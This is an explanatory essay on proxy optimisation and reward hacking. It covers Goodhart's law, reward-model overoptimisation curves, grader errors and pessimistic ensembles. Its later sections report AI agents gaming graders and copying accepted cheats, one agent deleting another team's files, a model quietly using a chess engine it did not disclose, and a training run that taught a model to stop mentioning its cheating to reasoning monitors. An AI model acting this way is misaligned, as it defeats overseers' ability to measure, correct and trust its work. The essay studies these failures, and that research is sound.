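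### Systems that have already used up the free improvements

In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth gives a reason to expect that raising a single measure in an established organisation will make something else worse. People usually agree quickly to changes that improve one thing without harming another, so after a while only changes that involve a trade-off are left. Economists call this state Pareto-optimal. Wentworth offers no data to show that most organisations have reached it, and many schools probably haven't.

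The harm to V may not be immediate. In Neth's example, the state (2, 4) uses the whole budget and is worth 6. It could describe a school that spends too much time on curiosity and too little on reading. Raising x from there lowers y at once, but V improves until both reach 3.32, then drops back to 6 at (4, 2) and eventually to 4.25. Wentworth's example of a similar starting point is a nail factory so perfectionist that it makes too few nails.

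This also helps explain why people come to trust a proxy that later fails. While there are spare resources, x can rise without lowering y, so x and V improve together and people collect evidence that x is a good proxy. Wentworth, replying to a reader, notes that x would not have looked like a good proxy without this early period. The evidence is accurate, but it was collected while there were spare resources, and further optimisation will use them up.

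### Including every feature with the wrong weights

Adding the missing features to a proxy does not guarantee a good outcome, even if the proxy then includes every feature people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every such feature but may trade the features off at the wrong rates. Maximising one of these proxies leads to a Pareto-optimal state, but any Pareto-optimal state, however bad, can be reached by maximising some proxy of this kind.

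In Neth's example, the worst Pareto-optimal states are the corners, worth 4.25. How easily a proxy ends in one depends on how wrong its weights are:

| Proxy | Final x | Final y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10x + y | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on x lowers V by less than 3 percent, and the weight has to be 19 times too large before the result is as bad as omitting y. With this budget, giving curiosity a roughly guessed weight is much better than leaving it out.

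Cross and colleagues also give an example in which the proxy is right about nearly everything. A railway controller can set two switches in four ways, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI system could rate the other three settings exactly as people do but rate the crash highest. If it then optimises completely, it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

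### When no increase in the proxy can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for the much stronger guarantee that no increase in M can ever lower V. They compare policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. They call M and V hackable if one available policy has a higher expected M but a lower expected V than another, and unhackable otherwise.

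Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of V. If M counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. But if M counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on M than cleaning the other two rooms, though it adds half as much to V.

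A proxy with the wrong weights can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose M gives 1 point for each clean room. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2, no increase in M lowers V. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, increasing M can lower V, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, scores higher on M than cleaning only the kitchen.

The proxy that omits only the kitchen was unhackable when the robot acted deterministically, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both M and V. Another policy, which cleans the attic 40 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, earns 0.4 on M and 1.4 on V. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises M but lowers V.

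Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are available, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because V and M are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the weights point in different directions, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can randomise freely can always make that change.

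The theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded. It holds for the set of all policies that come close to maximising M, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because small changes in the frequencies remain possible in both.

If the list of policies is finite, however, and the policies don't all behave alike, every V has at least one proxy that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently from V and isn't constant. One way to find such a proxy is to start with the weights of V and gradually turn them towards their opposites, avoiding weights that make all policies equal. Two policies must tie before they change places in the ranking, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ties some policies that V ranks differently but never reverses V's order.

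There may be little room for such simplification. In a tiny world with four non-random policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could give two policies the same value, but any proxy that gave three the same value gave every policy the same value. The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that a particular school test or reward model is safe.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to the shortest useful list of policies, which contains only a reference policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. The definition then depends only on whether the proxy-maximising policy is worse than the reference. A school board considering one reform needs to know this about that reform, not a guarantee about every possible reform.

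### Does this mean never trusting a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, at least if the agent can randomise freely. The claim about safety goes further than the theorem, because hackability means only that a harmful change exists, not that an optimiser will make it. They acknowledge this, and also that their definition includes cases that are no cause for concern. A dishwashing robot that happened to solve climate change would score low on M and high on V, which makes the pair hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to learn this while being rewarded for clean dishes. They mention an experiment with hand-built proxies in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

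An imperfect proxy can make V rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which V can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Some proxy errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies a common training method that gradually makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. Training on the true goal V can stall for a very long time on mediocre outputs if they score above average and the model already produces them more often than the best ones. A proxy M that wrongly gives the mediocre outputs a low score avoids this stall. The paper proves that training on V can take arbitrarily longer to reach a high V than training on such an M.

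*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against fixed proxies, but it also contains an argument for using them in moderation. It considers an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, and proves that, under certain conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want to avoid catastrophe. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which makes the designer's task harder than it probably is in practice.

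Yet they also prove that even a tiny amount of information can produce a proxy that improves on the starting point, if the optimisation is weak enough and the initial options are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Like the theorem about finite lists, it shows that a helpful proxy exists but doesn't guarantee that people will find it.

These results are a good reason not to maximise a fixed proxy without limit when it omits something valuable that competes for the same resources. They don't support a general rule against proxies. A state that merely reads its test scores takes no school time away from curiosity, and a board that picks one of its existing schools to expand cannot push any feature below that school's current level. Even a board that tries to raise scores may do some good, particularly if its schools waste time they could spend on reading.

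## Learned rewards and automatic graders under optimisation

A school board can buy a reading test, but the company that wants software to write helpful explanations for pupils has no ready-made test of helpfulness and has to build one. It builds the test in stages, and each stage adds its own error.

### From an intention to a trained model

The company turns its intention, V, into instructions such as "choose the clearer and more accurate explanation" for the teachers who will do the rating. The instructions may leave out part of V, such as whether pupils still remember the explanation a week later. "Clearer" can also mean several things, which adds definitional uncertainty.

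The teachers then compare pairs of explanations. A tired teacher sometimes clicks on the wrong one, which is random error. Other errors are systematic, because raters can reward only what they can see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Next, the company fits a reward model to the ratings. The usual method assumes that

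P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(M_A − M_B)))

so if explanation A scores one point higher than B, teachers should prefer it 73 percent of the time. Fitting adds error because the company has a limited number of ratings and the reward model can learn only so much from them. It also reduces each explanation to one number. If half the teachers want a worked example and the other half want a short definition, the two kinds of explanation get equal scores, although no teacher thinks they are equally good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression. Very different texts can end up with the same score, such as a valid proof and a made-up argument.

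Finally, the company trains the writing model, which researchers call the policy, to raise M. This changes which texts the model writes, but not the score of any particular text. Suppose that, among the explanations the teachers rated, the longer ones were always better. The reward model may learn to score longer explanations higher, and the policy may then write explanations far longer than any the teachers saw, even though the extra length no longer helps.

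We can divide the discrepancy in the same way. Let I be a text's value under the instructions, and H the value that an unlimited number of ratings would give it. Then

ξ = M − V = (M − H) + (H − I) + (I − V)

Collecting more ratings or training a larger reward model reduces only M − H. The teachers' shared biases contribute to H − I, and whatever the instructions left out contributes to I − V.

Many developers save money by replacing human raters with an AI model. H then reflects that model's biases and blind spots, and Wang and colleagues warn that the policy can learn to produce outputs that score well because of them.

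### When the grader is a program

A program can grade some tasks. If the company wants code that sorts pupils' marks, it can run the code on a few lists and check the results. Programmers call these checks unit tests. Like a teacher's opinion, unit tests are a proxy for what the company wants, and errors arise in similar places, even though the tests seem much more objective.

The written specification may leave out a requirement, such as what to do when a mark is missing. The tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so if there are three test lists, a program that stores the three sorted answers will pass. A test can also be too strict and fail a good program for printing an extra space, or fail at random because the computer was busy and the program ran out of time.

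Reducing the result to pass or fail adds another error, because it discards how the program reached that result. In mathematics, a model that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that works it out.

The last error appears only during training or use. For example, a policy that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests. Studying the tests alone would not reveal this error, because it depends on what the policy can access.

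### The gold reward experiment

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the founding experiment on what happens when a policy optimises a reward model too hard. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its scores the gold reward and treated them as the truth.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, always marking the text with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the proxy score using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring texts more likely. The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score,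 then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The formula can be derived by ranking the original model's texts by score, so that each text has a percentile u between 0 and 1. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a text at percentile u by n × u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning texts. The average of log u over those texts is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n if no scores tie. For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

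The gold reward R followed two simple curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more gently after its peak and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

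The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and two choices of β:

| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Reducing β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter and moves it from about 150 candidates to about 1,400. In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so with larger reward models the gold reward peaked higher and after more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size.

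Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

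A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes still add to the divergence. So a developer who knows that best-of-64 is safe, at 3.2 nats, can't conclude that a policy is safe when reinforcement learning has moved it by 3.2 nats.

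### What the gold reward leaves out

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell mainly because optimisation produced texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. This is the extremal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Random rating errors cannot explain the fall, because the gold model never mislabelled a pair at random. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy cannot explain it either, because the expected goal would then keep rising with the score.

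The experiment measures only one part of the discrepancy, M − H, using the gold model's score as H. It cannot reveal errors in the raters' judgement or the instructions, because it defines the gold score as correct. The proxy and gold models were also all built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that human raters would not make. Both limitations suggest that real policies could go wrong sooner than the curves imply.

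*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The language model GPT-4 judged how often a policy's answers beat answers written by people. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers does not fully explain it.

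The rise and fall is not universal, however. Khalaf and colleagues described other patterns, and Gui and colleagues found that the top-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, though their tests stopped at 32 answers per question. Gao's experiment still shows that a proxy score can rise while performance on the real goal falls. But a developer could not rely on its coefficients for a new reward model, task or training method, and would have to measure the curve again.

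Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy. Cheating can raise the score suddenly with little KL divergence. If a policy goes from cheating in one run in 1,000 to one in three, and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 1.7 nats, roughly half that of best-of-64 sampling.

### Random error and error that a model can learn

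Random grading errors are a nuisance in training, but they don't give the policy anything to exploit. Suppose a grader passes each wrong answer with probability a and fails each right answer with probability b, regardless of what else is in the answer. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected score is

a + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a + b is less than 1, the policy can raise this score only by being right more often. If a and b are both 0.2, a 10-percentage-point increase in p raises the score by only 6 points. The developer needs nearly three times as many graded answers to detect the same improvement, but training still favours correct answers.

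Random slips by human raters have a similar effect. If 20 percent of the clicks are wrong at random, an explanation that every teacher prefers wins only 80 percent of its comparisons. The reward model will understate how much better that explanation is, though it will still rank it first given enough ratings. But if the teachers consistently favour confident explanations, more ratings will only make the reward model learn that bias more accurately.

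Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured errors that a policy could plausibly learn to exploit. Their AI judge read records of customer-service tasks and decided whether an agent had succeeded, and they compared its verdicts with a check of the database. With general grading instructions, the judge passed 17.3 percent of the failed attempts. Such judges tend to pass an agent that explains its plan and ends with a polished confirmation, even though the booking never went through.

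Quinn and colleagues then had a program rewrite the grading instructions using examples with known outcomes, which reduced false passes to 11.5 percent. This improvement is uncertain because it is based on only three attempts. They trained no agent against either judge, so their figures show the judges' error before any optimisation against them.

How much that starting error matters depends on its cause. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and 17.3 percent of wrong ones, and the policy is right 40 percent of the time. Its average score is 0.50. If the false passes are random, getting 60 percent of the answers right raises the score to 0.67. But if the grader passes wrong answers whenever they end with a polished confirmation, the policy can learn to end every answer that way. Its average score then rises to 1, although it is still right only 40 percent of the time.

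Both graders have the same false-pass rate at the start, so a developer cannot tell which one they have by measuring that rate. Grading each answer twice and requiring two passes would help with the random errors, cutting false passes from 17.3 to 3.0 percent if the errors were independent. It would not stop the polished confirmations from passing. It also would not help with Quinn's judge, which ran on a setting meant to give the same verdict every time it reads the same record.

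Even random false passes are a problem for someone who picks a single answer. If the policy is right 40 percent of the time, 79 percent of the answers that pass are right, and generating more candidates doesn't raise that share. On a harder task, where the policy is right only 5 percent of the time, the share falls to 23 percent. Training is less affected because it averages over many answers, and right answers always earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0.173 on average.

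A cheat that works can also spread from one AI agent to another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

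Catching a cheat only partly helped, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had earlier seen an empty record. Agents can copy a method that reliably fools a grader, but not the grader's random mistakes.

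### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists results for several of them:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
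|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using. This increased the free space, M, but damaged the work that the space was for.

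The confidence intervals are wide (for example, 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise.

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable, but in Gray Swan's results some of the strongest models cheated least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5. Developers can apparently train models to cheat less on tasks like these. The graders may still be just as easy to fool, though, and a model may behave differently on other tasks.

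In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine available on the computer in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

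Five games is a small sample, but a change from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is very unlikely to be luck. At least part of the apparent cheating therefore came from the vague instruction, which is an error in I − V. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count a chess engine as part of its ability. But the wording doesn't explain why Astra failed to mention the engine.

The number of cheats found also depends on the detection method. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to read the models' reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, five models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, with GPT-5.4 the highest at 67 of 475. Asking the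 models afterwards was not a reliable check, because their answers did not always disclose the attempts.

A cheating rate is therefore another proxy with its own discrepancy. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces one source of error by planting known loopholes in programming tasks, so that a program rather than an AI judge can detect when an agent uses one. However, this method misses any other loopholes an agent might find.

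Cheating may be part of a broader tendency. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more when acting as agents also more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The essay calls this weak evidence, because both behaviours could reflect what a developer chose to prioritise.

### When training changes the instrument

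Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to write code only for the visible tests. The developers are then using mentions of cheating as a proxy measure of how much cheating occurs.

In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, the penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of training to 36.4 percent by the end. These results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's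 Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Suppose the number of cheats rose in line with those features of the solutions, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was declining.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although this comparison involves only two runs.

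In Gao's experiment, the reward model stayed the same while the policy moved towards texts that it scored inaccurately. In Google's run, training changed the reasoning used to detect cheating, because the model that cheated also wrote that reasoning. A developer who had carefully validated the reasoning before training, and found that it revealed 89 percent of cheats, would have been wrong to rely on that figure afterwards.

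## Putting uncertainty about the proxy into the objective

Developers who know that a reward model has errors can try to account for them in the optimisation. The optimiser would then maximise its best estimate of the goal V instead of the score M, allowing for what the developers believe about the discrepancy ξ. Whether this changes its choices depends on those beliefs.

### Why admitting doubt may change nothing

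In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that knows M exactly but has only a vague idea of ξ. It thinks that any pattern of discrepancies is as likely as its mirror image, in which every overestimate becomes an equally large underestimate. The expected goal value of any plan is

E(V) = M − E(ξ)

and E(ξ) is zero, because the mirror images cancel. The plan with the highest expected V is therefore the plan with the highest M. However unsure the agent is about the goal, it behaves exactly as if M were the goal.

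Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart's law don't really believe in this symmetry. Suppose M is the number of straight pieces of metal a factory makes and V is the number of real nails. A powerful agent that maximised M would eventually make a vast number of metal pieces and hardly any nails. Since V = M − ξ, the mirror image of V is M + ξ, or 2M − V, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The agent would score very highly on this mirror-image goal. A symmetric distribution makes that goal as plausible as V, even though nobody wants it.

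Maximising the proxy is expected to serve the goal worse than some default policy, such as carrying on as before, and this alone breaks the symmetry. For it to be true, switching from the default policy to the proxy-maximising one must raise ξ by more than it raises M. The agent can discard every pattern of discrepancies in which this doesn't happen, and the average of the remaining patterns is no longer zero.

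For example, a school board could add an hour of reading each day or have pupils read all day. The board thinks that four patterns of discrepancies are equally likely:

| Change from the present timetable | One extra hour | Reading all day |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the score, M | 6 | 10 |
| ξ, first pattern | 1 | 15 |
| ξ, mirror image of the first | −1 | −15 |
| ξ, second pattern | 3 | 5 |
| ξ, mirror image of the second | −3 | −5 |

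The expected gain in V is 6 for the extra hour and 10 for reading all day, so the board chooses reading all day. Now suppose the board is sure that reading all day would be worse than the present timetable. Then ξ must be above 10 for that plan, which is true only in the first pattern. The expected gain becomes 5 for the extra hour and −5 for reading all day, so the board chooses the extra hour.

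Armstrong notes that this fact rules out more patterns for a more powerful agent. An agent that can raise M by 1,000 can discard every pattern in which ξ rises by less than 1,000.

### How much one fact is worth

The school example makes this look easier than it is, because only four patterns are possible. One reader of Armstrong's post objected that finding one plan to be bad may reveal little about the others. If the board sees no connection between the discrepancies of different plans, it will move on to the plan with the next highest score, such as reading all day except for ten minutes. Someone replying in the discussion accepted that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

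Another reader showed that an agent may know its budget and know that the proxy leaves out one feature, and still not be able to tell when to stop without knowing how much that feature is worth. Suppose the proxy is M = x, the true value is V = x + 2y, and x and y can add up to at most 20. They start at x = 2 and y = 10. Raising x to 10 increases V from 22 to 30, but raising it to 20 forces y down to zero and V down to 20. If y were worth only half as much as x, the same changes would raise V from 7 to 15 and then to 20.

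A third objection is that nobody can subtract V from M to find out what ξ is usually like. Suppose the goal is to make paintings that a man called Gordon finds beautiful. An agent can ask Gordon to rate some paintings, but his ratings are another measurement of his sense of beauty, with their own errors. If his idea of beauty is vague, there is definitional uncertainty as well. The reply was that knowing a measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances is still much better than nothing. That seems right, but it means that beliefs about ξ have to come from somewhere other than M.

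### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that those beliefs could come from the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on land with only dirt and grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava.

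Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it led to good behaviour in the environment she was designing for:

P(M | V) ∝ exp(k × average V achieved by pursuing M in the training environment)

Here k measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If k is zero, her choice gives no information about V, and if k is large, she almost always picks one of the best rewards available. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible goal is, given the reward she wrote.

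Alice's reward is good evidence about dirt and grass, because the wrong weights for those would have caused bad behaviour in training. It is no evidence about lava, because the training environment had none. The robot would have behaved the same way there whether her true goal gives lava −10, 0 or +10 points, so it should consider all three values possible.

This is still not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the three values are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through. The values cancel as they do in Armstrong's argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot risk-averse as well. The robot samples possible goals and judges each plan by the goal that gives it the lowest value. Lava then counts as −10, and the robot goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another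 form of risk aversion, in which the robot prefers actions whose reward varies little across the possible goals.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and about 5 percent of each test map was lava. The risk-averse robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and perceived each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The method did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The software labelled some lava squares as targets, which gave the robot less reason to doubt them.

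When a robot judges plans by their worst case, its choice can depend on where each goal's zero point is set, which is usually arbitrary. Suppose that plans A and B are worth 10 and 0 under one possible goal, and 5 and 6 under another. A's worst case is 5 and B's is 0, so the robot picks A. If it instead sets the value of B to zero under both goals, A is worth 10 or −1, so it picks B, even though each goal still ranks the plans as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they set the zero point at the robot's average behaviour in training.

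A larger limitation is that the true goal, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities the robot considers. The method also assumes that designers make independent mistakes rather than systematic ones. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would need to ask their designers questions in such cases.

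### Pessimism, step by step

Researchers who train language models use a similar idea called pessimism. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) justify it by pointing out that when two answers have almost the same estimated reward, but the higher estimate is much less certain, it is more sensible to choose the other answer.

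A pessimistic optimiser starts with a range of plausible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. It subtracts a penalty from each answer's average reward, with a larger penalty for a wider range, and picks the answer with the highest remaining reward. Shrinkage also penalises noisy estimates, but it is designed to estimate the expected reward correctly rather than deliberately underestimate it.

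Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula that covers several versions of this idea:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, and E is the average over its plausible values. We can derive the formula by imagining an opponent who can replace the optimiser's beliefs about r with more pessimistic ones. The opponent minimises the expected reward under the new beliefs plus a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence between the old beliefs and the new ones. The effective reward is the minimum of this sum. A smaller β reduces the penalty for pessimistic beliefs, so the optimiser becomes more cautious.

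If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, the opponent's best move is to lower the mean by variance/β. This costs half as much as it takes away, which leaves

effective reward = mean − variance/(2β)

Suppose β = 1 and one answer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The opponent lowers the mean by 4 and incurs a penalty of 2, which is added back, so the effective reward is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. A second answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective reward of 1.875, so the optimiser chooses it. If β is above about 1.9, the optimiser chooses the first answer instead.

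If the two means are correct, choosing the second answer lowers expected reward by one point. Pessimism therefore needs a justification beyond the uncertainty itself. One justification is that a bad outcome would be especially harmful. Another is that the chosen answer's mean is likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

Hahami and colleagues also derived an optimistic formula, which gives mean + variance/(2β) for a normal distribution. Under this formula, the two answers would score 5 and 2.125. The mathematics works equally well for both formulas, and developers choose the pessimistic one because they worry about reward hacking.

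### Three ways to combine several reward models

The usual way to get a range of plausible rewards is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. Developers have combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues showed that all three are special cases or approximations of their formula. The formula approaches the average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance matches the formula exactly for normal distributions.

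Suppose four reward models give an answer 5 points and a fifth gives it 0. The average is 4 and the variance is also 4.

| β | Exact formula | Average − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

At β = 0.25, subtracting the variance gives a lower score than any of the five models did, which is hard to justify.

Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores from K models, the typical error is √(2/(K − 1)) of the true variance, which is about 71 percent for five models and 20 percent for 51. The uncertainty estimates also need checking against real outcomes. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a framework for building reward models that predict upper and lower bounds and testing whether those bounds are accurate.

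### Do ensembles work?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules using the same design as Gao's gold reward experiment. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models worked in ensembles of five. The models in each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the preferences reversed.

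The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per question. All three rules improved the final gold reward over a typical single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined with the average rule but not with the two pessimistic rules. An average can still be too high if one model badly overestimates an answer.

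In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which also limited improvement. Four or five reward models were usually enough, and the exact size of the variance deduction made little difference.

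Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β to set that deduction. For a weight of 0.01, this means subtracting 50 times the variance. Coste and colleagues got good results in reinforcement learning when they subtracted only 0.1 times the variance, so developers should test the suggested value before adopting it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β need not equal the KL weight.

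Like Gao's experiment, this one could not test how ensembles cope with errors that all the raters share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch, then turned each into a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task. On ordinary test data the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. This suggests that many of their errors on top-scoring answers differed, as an ensemble requires.

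The researchers then used best-of-n to summarise Reddit posts and counted how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

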